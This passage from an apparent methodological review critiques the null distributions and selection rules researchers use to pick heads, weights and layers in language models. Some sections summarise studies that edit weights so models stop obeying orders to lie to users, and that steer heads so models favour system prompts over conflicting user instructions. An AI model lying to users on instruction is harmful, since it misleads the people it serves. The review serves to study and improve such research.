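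They trace the problem to heavy-tailed nulls, in which shuffled labels occasionally produce extreme scores. A few such scores can inflate the standard deviation and push the cutoff above any score that shuffling produces. If the null for Qwen-7B's best head was centred on 0.5, a cutoff of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of 0.21. The standard deviation was about 0.11 for the typical head in that model and about 0.05 for the typical head in Qwen-3B.

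This cutoff can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose that 190 of 200 shuffles give a head an AUROC of 0.50 and the other 10 give 0.05. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the cutoff, two standard deviations above the mean, is about 0.67. A head that scores 0.65 fails even though no shuffle scored above 0.50, because the 10 low scores increase the standard deviation and raise the cutoff. If those 10 shuffles give 0.95 instead, the cutoff is about 0.72 and 5% of shuffles exceed it, more than twice the 2.3% expected under a normal null.

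The rule is also too lenient for a search over many heads. If every null distribution in Qwen-7B were normal, about 18 of the 784 heads would pass the second condition by chance. Counting how many shuffles exceeded the real score requires no assumption about the shape of the null distribution. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend dropping the second condition in future searches over heads. They had fixed the rule before collecting data, so they reported its results as their main ones, with the max-statistic results alongside.

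Heads with unusually wide null distributions can raise the max-statistic threshold for every other head, so a head with a narrow null distribution might fail even if it scores far above all of its own shuffles.

Beating a threshold set by shuffling outcomes would not prove that a head detects capitulation, either. Heads in the first layer have barely begun to process the text and cannot represent a coming decision, yet 57% of those in Qwen-7B beat their own thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the network. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so when the same question had two different outcomes, the types of objection also differed. Qwen-7B gave in more often to simple doubts than to emotional appeals, so a head that merely recognizes the wording would score above chance. Shuffling outcomes also breaks the link between wording and outcome, so the null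 does not account for it.

The same study removed directions from the residual stream to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In Qwen-7B, where the best direction had an AUROC of 0.778, the rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Qwen-1.5B, a direction with an AUROC of 0.632 was well above its shuffled-label threshold, but removing it had no clear effect. Removing a direction with an AUROC of 0.710 from Llama-8B also had no clear effect. Three models are too few to establish a useful cutoff, but they show that a direction can be statistically significant without the model relying on it.

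### When nearly every head scores well

The opposite problem arises when nearly every head carries the information. All of these heads score above chance, and the top-ranked ones can still look like specialists. Suppose that each of 1,024 heads has a true accuracy of 80% and a researcher measures them on 600 items. If their errors are independent, the best head would score about 85% and the worst about 75% by luck. Testing each head against 50% would not reveal that the heads differ only by noise.

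Truthfulness can come close to this situation. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting whether a statement or answer is true. The method trains a probe on every head, keeps the best probe in each layer and averages their predictions over all layers. For comparison, Guo, Wu and colleagues replaced the best head in each layer with a random one or the worst. The figures below are averages over three models and three sets of statements.

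| Head used in each layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.888 |
| Worst | 0.877 |

Ranking the heads adds very little for this purpose. Random heads were never more than 0.007 behind the best ones. Averaging over 28 or 32 layers hides some of the differences between individual heads, but Guo and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer largely duplicate one another. The correlation between these heads' predictions averaged 0.65 to 0.75, and by one measure a layer of about 30 heads contained only four to six independent signals.

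This fits the wide spread of probe accuracy in *LocUS*, which held for toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy. But when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the TruthfulQA ranking on Llama 2 7B in *IDEEA*, they found that most heads were near chance, with the accurate ones concentrated in the middle layers. The pattern was much the same on the training and validation questions, so it was not due to chance. Guo and colleagues tested the same model on other collections of true and false statements, which suggests that whether a few heads stand out depends heavily on the data.

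Even a head that stands out may be a poor place to intervene, because a probe measures what it can read from the head, not what the head contributes to the output. *LocUS* uses this to explain why its method, which favours heads that write strongly towards relevant words, changed behaviour more than Inference-Time Intervention in eight of nine comparisons with the same number of heads. With only its head selection, and without its restrictions on the steering direction, the method still did better in seven. However, it damaged fluency more in all nine, so part of the advantage may come from stronger steering.

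The TruthfulQA experiments show a similar gap between detecting truth and steering a model toward it. Li and colleagues compared several directions for shifting the selected heads. Using the probe's weights raised the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, while using the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. They conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model write truthfully.

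## Does subtracting a control task isolate what is specific to the target?

Subtracting a control task can remove components that matter for every task, but those that remain may not be specific to the target. Some weights and heads score highly on almost any text, so a list of the components that matter most for solving math problems will include many that the model also needs for reading. Researchers therefore subtract the control task's list or scores from the target's. Either way, they need to know what the subtraction would leave if the target and the control did not differ.

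### The set-difference rule

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, developed a method called MathNeuro to find weights that a language model uses for mathematics but not for other tasks. The weight W(i,j) multiplies input j on its way to output i. Its score is its magnitude times the size of that input, summed over a sample of texts:

S(i,j) = Σ |W(i,j)| × ‖X(j)‖

Here ‖X(j)‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all tokens in a text. MathNeuro lists the top K% of weights in each layer for math problems and the top K% for a control task, such as reading comprehension or general knowledge questions. It keeps the weights that are only on the math list. Wei and colleagues (2024) had earlier contrasted a safety dataset with a general one in a similar way.

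Christ and colleagues took five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and zeroed the weights left on the math list after the subtraction. This destroyed the models' ability to solve grade-school math problems, while accuracy on the control tasks fell about as much as it did when the same number of random weights were zeroed. Zeroing the whole math list ruined performance on the control tasks too, so the subtraction clearly helped. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) raised math performance by 4% to 17%. Christ and colleagues tried eight cutoffs between 0.01% and 15% and reported the best, which could exaggerate a small gain but could hardly produce a near-total loss of math ability.

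*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scaled up the weights that remained. All six models improved at naming words with unrelated meanings, but the researchers had used that same test to choose the cutoff, strength and prompts for each model from at least 96 combinations. However, human raters also found the edited models' answers more original on two other tasks, so this search does not explain the whole effect.

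### How many weights survive by chance

If the target and control rankings are independent and the cutoff is 4%, each weight on the target list has a 4% chance of also being on the control list, so subtracting the control list leaves about 96% of the target list. A researcher could then report that nearly all the weights important for mathematics are specific to mathematics, even if both rankings were random.

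Real rankings are far from independent because both scores include the weight's magnitude, so a large weight tends to score highly on any text. A more realistic null is that the two lists are noisy measurements of the same ranking. This is a form of the label null, since swapping the two tasks would change nothing. The figures below are calculations that assume normally distributed scores and a 4% cutoff.

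| Correlation between the two scores | Share of the target list that survives | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 27% | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used set difference to look for weights that make models obey orders to lie. With a 4% cutoff, this method kept 0.7% to 1.1% of all weights. A correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 between the weights' scores on the two tasks would produce the same range even if no weights were specific to lying. Real differences between the tasks could also produce it, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is correct.

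Under this null, the survivors are mostly weights that barely made the target list. With a correlation of 0.95, a weight exactly at the cutoff would survive 61% of the time, and a weight one standard deviation above it would survive 0.3%. The highest-scoring weights almost always appear on both lists, so the rule removes them.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that the rule favours a middle band of weights even without noise. For a given input, a weight survives only if

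target cutoff / input size on target ≤ |W| < control cutoff / input size on control

Suppose both cutoffs are 20 and an input has size 10 on the target and 5 on the control. The rule keeps that input's weights if their magnitudes are between 2 and 4. It drops a weight of magnitude 5, even though the input is twice as active on the target as on the control. If another input has sizes 10.1 and 10, the rule keeps its weights with magnitudes between about 1.98 and 2, although the input is almost equally active on both tasks.

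The cutoffs also affect where the surviving weights appear. MathNeuro takes the same percentage of weights from every layer for both lists, so the surviving weights can be spread unevenly only if the lists overlap more in some layers than in others. Christ and colleagues found math-specific weights spread roughly evenly over the model's depth and took this as a sign that the model encodes mathematical reasoning throughout, but the even spread is weak evidence for that conclusion.

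### Swapping the target and the control

The number of weights that survive subtraction does not show that they are specific to the target task. If the math list and the reading list contain 40 weights each and share 30, subtracting reading from math leaves 10 "math-specific" weights, and subtracting math from reading leaves 10 "reading-specific" weights. The two counts are always equal when the lists have the same length, whatever the tasks are. Two 40-weight lists built from different batches of math problems would also leave 10 weights in each direction if they shared 30.

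A better test is to split the math problems into two halves, build a list from each, and subtract one list from the other. If the two math lists share 38 of their 40 weights, noise leaves about two after subtraction, so the ten left after subtracting the reading list are mostly due to a difference between the tasks. If the math lists share only 31, noise alone leaves nine, which is nearly as many. The reading list must come from a sample as large as each half, because smaller samples give noisier lists.

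Another check is to repeat the whole procedure on fresh texts. Under the null that both tasks measure the same ranking, a weight has the same probability p of appearing on either list. If the samples are independent, it appears on the target list but not the control list, and so survives the subtraction, with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. On average, then, at most a quarter of the survivors from one run would survive another. A much larger overlap would be grounds for rejecting the null.

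Christ and colleagues found that MathNeuro selects similar sets of weights from different random samples, which suggests that the sets are not just noise. They also found that one math problem and one control text were almost enough for the method to work, although the edit then did more damage to the control tasks. Neither result shows that the weights are specific to mathematics. Math problems contain many digits, and weights that merely respond to digits would be just as stable. Using texts full of dates and prices as the control would help rule this out.

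### Crossing both edits with both tasks

The swap is more informative if researchers edit the model with each list and test each edit on both tasks. Here is an invented example.

| Weights set to zero | Math accuracy lost | Reading accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Math list minus reading list | 40 points | 5 points |
| Reading list minus math list | 40 points | 5 points |

The bottom row shows that math accuracy is easier to damage than reading accuracy, so the top row alone is not strong evidence that the edit is specific to mathematics. Evidence of specificity would be an interaction, in which each edit does relatively more harm to its own task. In this example the interaction is (40 − 5) − (40 − 5) = 0. If the second edit had lowered math accuracy by 5 points and reading accuracy by 40, the interaction would have been (40 − 5) − (5 − 40) = 70.

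Math could easily be more fragile in practice. Christ and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, so one wrong step could make the final answer wrong. If an edit lowers the success rate of each step from 100% to 90%, the model solves a ten-step problem only 35% of the time but still answers a one-step question correctly 90% of the time.

MathNeuro's main experiments correspond to the top row and use random weights as a comparison. If fragility were the whole explanation, zeroing random weights should also have damaged mathematics disproportionately. But random weights usually score much lower than weights near the top of a ranking, so removing them is a milder intervention. The reverse list is a fairer comparison because it takes the same number of weights from each layer and, under the null, those weights lie close to the same cutoffs.

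Subtracting a control list does not guarantee that the edit spares the control task. CreativityNeuro's edits lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.13 points on average. Schapiro and colleagues then added the top weights for 20 MMLU questions to the subtracted list. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, yet accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They conclude that the models use overlapping weights for creative and factual tasks, but they leave open whether this is due to the scoring method. The extra drop is small and might be noise. Still, if MMLU depended on the top-ranked weights, removing them from the edit should have reduced the loss in accuracy.

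### Grading the contrast

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the subtraction of lists with a contrast between activity levels. They wrote prompts that order a model to answer general knowledge questions falsely, and matching prompts that ask for true answers. For each input j, they averaged its size over the first set of prompts to get F(j) and over the second to get T(j). They then calculated a contrast, and a score for each weight:

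c(j) = v F(j) − (1 − v) T(j), where v = r / (1 + r)

s(i,j) = |W(i,j)| × c(j)

They set r to 0.37, which makes v about 0.27. The contrast is then positive only if an input is more than 1/r, or about 2.7, times as active when the model is told to give a false answer. The false-answer prompts were somewhat longer, but the extra length alone could raise this ratio to only about 1.26. They selected the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix, then shrank them, deleted them or reversed their signs.

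Their main test was LIARS' BENCH, which instructs a model to deceive the user about a fact. An answer counts as honest if it matches the one the unedited model gives when asked plainly. Across five models, honest responses averaged 84.9% with the graded contrast, 76.6% with set difference and 63.0% with no edit. Although set difference raised the average, it made two of the five models slightly less honest.

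They also ran a more closely matched comparison, in which both rules used the same prompt sets, editing strengths and validation checks. The figures below are honest-response rates.

| Model | No edit | Set difference | Graded contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 78.9% | 93.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.2% | 75.6% | 89.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4% | 57.6% | 58.0% |
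| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 79.0% | 94.3% |

The graded rule's advantage is clear in Llama, Falcon and Qwen, and within the margin of error in the other two. In Llama, both edits made the model much more honest, yet the two rules selected almost entirely different weights. The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of shared weights divided by the number on either list, was at most 0.04. The set-difference list is much shorter, so the index at the 4% cutoff could not have exceeded about 0.28 even if the graded list had contained every weight on it. But only 4% to 10% of the set-difference weights were also on the graded list, and a random list as long as the graded one would include about 4% of them. Neither list can therefore be the only set of weights that makes these models obey an order to lie.

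Most of the graded list was filler. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of all weights had positive scores, and the rule filled the rest of its 4% quota with weights that scored close to zero. Editing only the positive-scoring weights gave an honest-response rate of 85.0%, the same as editing the full list under the same grader, while editing only the filler gave 65.1%, close to the rate with no edit.

Because the 4% is a quota, only the number of positive-scoring weights could indicate how many matter, and that number depends heavily on r. When the researchers applied the method to instructions to give sexist answers, 0.02% to 0.12% of inputs had a positive contrast at r = 0.37, and about 19% to 26% did at r = 0.9. The method is also inconsistent about which weights it selects, as two separate sets of 25 prompts produced lists that shared only 49% to 58% of their positive-scoring weights.

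Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested the rule when there was nothing to find, by replacing the orders to answer falsely with reworded requests for the truth, so that both sets of prompts asked for true answers. The rule still selected its full quota of weights, and 91% of them were also on the original list, built from orders to lie. Deleting the newly selected weights changed the rate of lying by only 0.1 points on average, while deleting those on the original list reduced it by 13.5 points. That reduction must therefore depend on the remaining 9% of the original list.

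Grading the difference is not enough on its own. Setting r to 1 turns the contrast into a plain difference, so any input slightly more active under the false-answer prompts gets a positive score. With r = 0.37, deleting the selected weights made Llama answer 94.1% of validation questions honestly and barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. With r = 1, the same procedure severely damaged the model, and it answered only 4.4% honestly. The plain difference probably selects inputs that are large on all text, because even a small relative difference gives them a high score.

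The contrast also isolates something broader than lying. Lists built from requests for fiction or for honest mistakes reduced lying by 22.2 and 18.3 points, more than the list built from explicit orders to lie. The researchers conclude that the method detects orders to state a falsehood rather than an intention to deceive. In Llama, a list built from orders to give sexist answers also made the model more honest when told to lie. This partial version of the crossed test suggests that the two lists affect some shared process of following such orders.

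### Heads that matter where nothing is decided

Instead of another task, a control can use positions in the text where the model is not making the decision being studied. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used this kind of control to examine how the language model Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each code begins with a letter for a broad clinical area, and the model writes this letter as a single token.

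Saha Roy measured the model's margin of preference for the letter it wrote over the alternatives, and how much this margin fell when a head's average output replaced its actual output at that position. The study measured this drop directly for the most promising heads and estimated it for the rest of the model's 1,600 heads. A head's score is positive if the head increases the margin and negative if it reduces it.

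For comparison, Saha Roy drew 2,000 "NULL events" from ordinary prose, at least eight tokens away from any code, and gave each a random letter as its target. Saha Roy then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. If no head had any effect on these letters, the procedure should flag no heads at least 95% of the time. It flagged 309 heads as positive and 282 as negative, together 37% of all heads.

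These heads do have real effects, but the effects have nothing to do with choosing a diagnosis. According to Saha Roy, some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters wherever they act, which shifts the score of any letter in a consistent way. The test was rejecting the hypothesis that a head has no effect on letters at all, when the relevant null is that it has no additional effect at a decision. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at NULL events from its average effect at decisions:

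decision-specific effect = effect at decisions − effect at NULL events

Saha Roy compared one half of the NULL events with the other in the same way and found no heads in either direction.

The subtraction barely changed the top of the ranking, and the ten highest heads for choosing the letter kept their places. The heads with large effects at NULL events were mostly different. None of the 16 strongest heads at NULL events was among the 16 strongest at decisions, and only one head was in the top 40 for both. The subtraction also didn't produce a short list. Afterwards, 429 heads had significantly positive effects on the choice of letter and 546 had significantly negative effects. Saha Roy concludes that small effects are widespread and that only effect size can justify singling out a few heads.

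Those few are at least reproducible. When Saha Roy ranked the heads separately on two random halves of the patients, the two top-40 lists typically shared 38 heads.

The subtraction had a larger effect at the bottom of the ranking, which contains some heads with large general effects. Removing the 100 lowest-ranked heads reduced the model's margin for the chosen letter by 157%, almost as much as removing the 100 highest (160%). A reduction above 100% means the model prefers another letter. A researcher who had only removed heads might have concluded that the ranking was useless. But copying the top 100 heads' outputs into another patient's document restored 96% of the original preference, while copying the bottom 100 heads' outputs pushed the model further away from it.

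Subtraction also works only if the general effect is the same at decisions and at NULL events, and the random letters make this doubtful. At a typical decision, the chosen letter leads the alternatives by about 6 units. At a typical NULL event, the random letter trails them by about 5. Suppose a head increases every such gap by a tenth. It adds about 0.6 to the margin at the decision and takes about 0.5 away at the NULL event. The difference is about 1.1, so subtraction nearly doubles the head's general effect instead of removing it. Comparing halves of the NULL events would not reveal this, because the random letter trails in both halves. A better control would use the model's own preferred letter as the target at each NULL event.

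Saha Roy had already abandoned an earlier score after a similar check. That score measured how closely a head's output pointed in a fixed direction representing the correct diagnosis codes. In 800 simulated trials with nothing to find, the selection rule returned at least one head every time, whereas a properly calibrated test with the same 10% false-discovery limit would have done so in no more than about 80. Saha Roy traced the failure to each head having its own stable alignment with any fixed direction, even one unrelated to the decision.

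## What does a criterion based on signs establish?

A sign criterion establishes little by itself, because it often accepts half or more of the components even when there is no effect to find. The components that pass may still be good ones to change, but showing that takes other evidence.

The simplest sign criterion keeps every component that scores above zero. When the scores are noise that is symmetric around zero, it keeps half of the components, no matter how much data is collected. Averaging over 100 times as many prompts makes the noise in each score ten times smaller but does not change the chance that the score is positive. Requiring scores to exceed zero by a fixed margin helps, because fewer noise scores pass as the noise shrinks. Researchers can also require the same sign on many prompts, and the pass rate then depends on how they combine the results.

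### Two classes with opposite signs

Some rules compare two signs. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use one to choose the layers in which to steer a model. They run two classes of prompts through the model and average the final token's activations in each layer, which gives a positive mean p and a negative mean n. They then project both means onto a direction d and keep the layer if the results have opposite signs:

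(p · d)(n · d) < 0

Dang and Ngo argue that opposite signs mark the layers that represent the feature strongly. Opposite signs do put the classes further apart if the sizes of the two projections are fixed, so 3 and −1 are four units apart, while 3 and 1 are only two. But the sizes vary, and the rule uses only the signs. Means that project to 0.01 and −0.01 pass, while means that project to 12 and 2 fail, even though the second gap is 500 times as wide.

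The rule tests whether zero lies between the two projections, which may be unrelated to how well the classes separate. Adding the same vector to every activation in a layer would leave the difference between the classes unchanged, but it could change whether the layer passes.

### A direction taken from the same layer

Suppose that d is the difference between the layer's own means, p − n, and that θ is the angle between them. Then

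p · d = |p| (|p| − |n| cos θ)

n · d = |n| (|p| cos θ − |n|)

The first projection is always larger than the second, so opposite signs require the first to be positive and the second to be negative. Both conditions hold exactly when

cos θ < smaller norm / larger norm

If the norms are equal, the ratio is 1 and any two distinct means pass, however close they are. If the means have a cosine of 0.99, the layer passes only when their norms differ by less than about 1%.

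In Selective Steering, the norms are probably similar, because Dang and Ngo record activations after a normalization step and report that the two classes have similar activation norms throughout the model. The class means could still differ in length, because activations cancel more when averaged if they vary more within a class.

If the classes are the same size, centring the data guarantees that every layer passes. Subtracting the overall average from every activation turns the class means into (p − n)/2 and −(p − n)/2, which point in opposite directions and so have opposite signs along almost any direction, not just the chosen one. Without centring, a large shared component can make a layer fail. The internal states compared in *Bongard* (2026) had one dominant direction in common, and even unrelated pairs had a cosine of about 0.993. Most directions would give both members of such a pair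 the same sign. Centring can therefore change whether a layer passes without changing anything that the model represents.

A direction can also be useful when both means fall on the same side of zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the mean p of hidden states that lead to a correct answer when patched in and the mean n of those that do not. It uses the direction p − 0.5n rather than p − n. If p and n have equal norms, their projections onto this direction have opposite signs only if their cosine is below 0.5. The paper reports that the means are close together, so they would probably fail the sign test. Yet rotating one hidden state per question onto this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. The method needs the correct answers to build the directions, and it does not select layers. Still,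 the result suggests that steering can work without opposite signs.

### A random direction

If the direction has nothing to do with the means, the pass rate depends only on the angle between them. Within the plane that contains p and n, a random direction is equally likely to point any way. The line at right angles to it divides the plane into a positive and a negative half, and the chance that this line falls between p and n is

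θ / π

This is 50% for perpendicular means, 10% for means with a cosine of 0.95 (about 18 degrees apart), and 4.5% for means with a cosine of 0.99.

The angle varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the final hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia. At those cosines, a random direction would give two individual prompts opposite signs about 44% and 20% of the time. Class means are closer together, because averaging removes much of the variation between prompts. Dang and Ngo used 416 prompts per class. If both classes were random samples of that size from the same collection, and all activations had equal norms, the cosines between the means would be about 0.990 and 0.999, and a random direction would pass only about 4% and 1% of the time.

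The rule can be quite strict when the direction is random, but it becomes lenient when the direction comes from the same means the rule is supposed to test.

### Shuffled labels

Under the label null, each class mean is the same vector m plus leftover noise. The difference between the means is therefore only noise, but it still defines a direction along which the means are necessarily separated. Their signs along that direction differ only if zero falls between them.

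This is easy to calculate if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every dimension. Let D be the number of dimensions, N the number of prompts per class, and s the norm of the noise in a single activation divided by the norm of m. The midpoint between the two projections has a standard deviation of about |m| / √D, and half the gap is about s|m| / √(2N). If Z is a standard normal variable, the layer passes when

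|Z| < s √(D / 2N)

For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 416 prompts per class, the square root is 2.22, which gives these pass rates.

| Noise norm relative to the shared mean | Pass rate with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 18% |

In the first row, passing is almost no evidence that a layer is informative. Even if every informative layer passed, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. With 5,000 prompts per class, the pass rate in that row would fall to 48%, so a pass would be stronger evidence.

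Real activations, however, are not isotropic. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. If those contributions were isotropic, a cosine of −0.1 between two of them would be about six standard deviations from zero. When Patrawala and colleagues instead drew vectors independently from the layers' actual outputs, a typical case of cancellation was only about three standard deviations out. Chance alignments are therefore larger than the model's width suggests. If activations occupied only 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, the first two pass rates in the table would fall to 56% and 30%.

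Dang and Ngo's published rule uses one direction throughout the model. They calculate the difference between the means in every layer and choose the one with the highest average cosine to the others. This is reasonable because, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out, all layers add to the same residual stream, so their directions are comparable. But it means that the formula applies directly only to the layer that supplied the direction. In any other layer, the gap is multiplied by the cosine between that layer's own difference and the chosen direction. With a cosine of 0.5, the 97% in the table would become 73%.

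Neighbouring layers would also tend to pass or fail together, because the residual stream carries much of the same noise from one layer to the next. Even with shuffled labels, several consecutive layers could therefore pass, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence of a feature that emerges at a particular depth.

These calculations show that the null rate could be very high, but they do not give its value for any real model. To measure it, researchers would have to shuffle the labels, recalculate the means, choose the direction again and count the layers that pass. Dang and Ngo's rule typically selects about half of the layers, but without the null rate, researchers cannot tell whether that is more or fewer than chance would produce.

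### The selected layers still worked better

Dang and Ngo also compared their selection with other sets of layers and found large differences. The figures below show how often steering produced the target behaviour, according to one of their automatic judges.

| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Random half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
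| First half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| All | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours the selected layers, because Dang and Ngo tuned the steering angle for those layers and used the same angle for every other set. A random half of the layers might have done better at its own angle, but tuning would have to make a very large difference to close a gap of 66 to 85 points. Choosing layers by this rule clearly mattered for the method as they ran it.

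This is consistent with the calculations, which give pass rates for meaningless labels. These labels were meaningful, and a rule that accepts nearly everything under the null can still separate good layers from bad ones when the classes really differ.

The position of zero may also matter for this intervention. Selective Steering rotates activations around the origin, and in most of the models the strongest effects came at angles between 180 and 270 degrees. Suppose the two means project to 1 and −1. A rotation of 180 degrees swaps them, so each class ends up where the model normally represents the other. If they project to 12 and 10, the same rotation sends them to −12 and −10, far from either class. The sign rule would keep the first layer and reject the second, so it could be a good guide to where a rotation is safe, even if it is a poor guide to where the model represents the feature.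 Dang and Ngo do not test this explanation. One test would be to steer by adding a vector instead of rotating, since the effect of adding a vector on the gap between the classes does not depend on where zero is.

The choice of layers was not sufficient either. With the same layers and angle, an earlier rotation formula that changes the activations' norms produced the target behaviour at most 2.9% of the time.

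### Heads that favour the wrong instruction

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to attention heads. Developers usually want a model to follow their system prompt over a user's message when the two conflict, so the researchers look for heads that give the user's instruction too much influence.

They take the token that the model is about to write and calculate how much each head raises or lowers its score using information from each earlier token. Adding up these contributions over the system's instruction gives A, and adding them up over the user's instruction gives B. They select the head if

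B > A + ε

When ε is zero, this criterion is a sign test on the difference B − A, and a positive ε adds a margin. If swapping the two instructions would not change the distribution of the difference, half of the heads would pass without a margin and fewer would pass with one.

For selected heads, the method multiplies the vectors that carry the system's instruction by 3.5 and those that carry the user's by 0.25. In many models, several heads share these vectors, and the method edits the shared vectors if any head in the group passes. This can make a group much more likely to pass than a single head. In Llama-3.1-8B, where heads share vectors in groups of four, 94% of the groups would contain at least one passing head if each head passed independently half the time.

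Real differences are unlikely to be symmetric, though. An earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), added up the contributions of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of conflicting prompts. The model as a whole therefore leans towards the user, but a few heads with large contributions could account for this, so we cannot infer how many heads would pass. The user's instruction also comes later in the prompt, so a head that favours recent text could pass without responding to who gave the instruction.

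The earlier study also used a pair of signs to classify prompts. In 25.6% of prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the two instructions pushed the next token's score in opposite directions, which Zeng interprets as the model detecting the conflict. If the instructions' total effects on the score were independent and symmetric around zero, they would have opposite signs half the time, so the percentage means little without a baseline, such as the rate for prompts whose two instructions agree.

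As with Selective Steering, the best evidence for the selected heads comes from changing other heads instead. Zeng, Lee and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, using four versions of a test in which the system and user instructions conflict.

| Heads edited | Responses that follow the system | Responses that become repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–11% | not reported |
| Selected | 79–86% | 0.02% |
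| All | 81–86% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 59–69% | 0.35% |
| Only those not selected | 5–16% | 0.38% |

Editing the selected heads gave much higher accuracy than editing a random half and about the same accuracy as editing all heads, while editing the remaining heads gave little improvement over no editing. But the sets may have differed greatly in size, because the random set always contained half of the heads and the rule can select more or fewer. If the rule selected most heads, editing them would work about as well as editing all heads, and editing the rest would have little effect simply because there were few of them. The accuracy figures therefore can't separate the effect of which heads the method edits from the effect of how many it edits.

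The repetitive responses are better evidence that the rule distinguishes between heads. Editing only the heads it rejected produced about 19 times as many of these responses as editing the heads it selected. If the rejected heads were the smaller group, the number of heads edited could not explain this difference. Repetition was rare under every condition, but the rule apparently excluded heads that do more harm than good when edited.

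## How do rules for combining results change the pass rate?

Researchers usually test a component more than once, with different prompts, random seeds, layers or criteria. An aggregation rule combines the results into one decision per component, and the choice of rule can push the pass rate close to 100% or close to zero. Many more components pass by chance if one success is enough than if every test has to succeed.

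### Any, all or most

Suppose a component takes m independent tests and, when there is nothing to find, passes each with probability p. Its chance of passing at least one test is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

and its chance of passing all of them is pᵐ. With p = 0.05 and ten tests, the first formula gives 40%. Researchers who kept every head that was significant on at least one of ten independent sets of prompts would therefore select about 400 of 1,000 heads by chance.

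Rules that require some number of successes fall in between. The figures below are calculations for five independent tests.

| Rule | 5% pass each test | 50% pass each test | 90% pass each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 23% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| At least four | 0.003% | 19% | 92% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 3% | 59% |

A majority vote lowers the chance pass rate of a strict criterion, which noise passes less than half the time, and raises that of a lenient one. It doesn't change the rate for a sign criterion, because noise is as likely to give three or more positive signs out of five as three or more negative ones.

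The middle column also describes a component whose true score is exactly at the cutoff. Such a component appears on about half of the lists, and a four-of-five rule keeps it only 19% of the time. Consensus rules are therefore good at removing borderline components.

### Seeds that share their noise

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but runs with different random seeds often aren't. If every seed uses the same prompts, a head that scores above zero because of a quirk in those prompts will probably do so with every seed. The table below shows how often noise passes a sign criterion with five seeds, assuming normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair of seeds.

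| Correlation between seeds | Positive in at least four | Positive in all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Drawing new prompts for each seed reduces the problem but may not remove it. If each seed draws n prompts at random from the same pool of N, the noise in two seeds' average scores has a correlation of about n/N.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used a four-of-five rule to select components of protein language models, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. They were looking for components that help a model fill a gap in one copy of a repeated segment by using the other copy. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the prediction and added them in order until the set preserved 85% of the model's performance. They did this with five seeds, each with its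 own sample of 500 proteins, and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five sets.

In the model ESM-3, each set contained about 158 of the 1,152 attention heads. In total, 180 heads appeared in at least one set and 149 in at least four. If the sets had been independent random draws of the same size, about 600 heads would have appeared in at least one set and about two in at least four. The samples did overlap, since two samples of 500 from a dataset of about 3,000 proteins would share about a sixth of their proteins. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of about one sixth would raise the expected number of heads in at least four sets from two to roughly ten, so the overlap cannot explain the observed 149.

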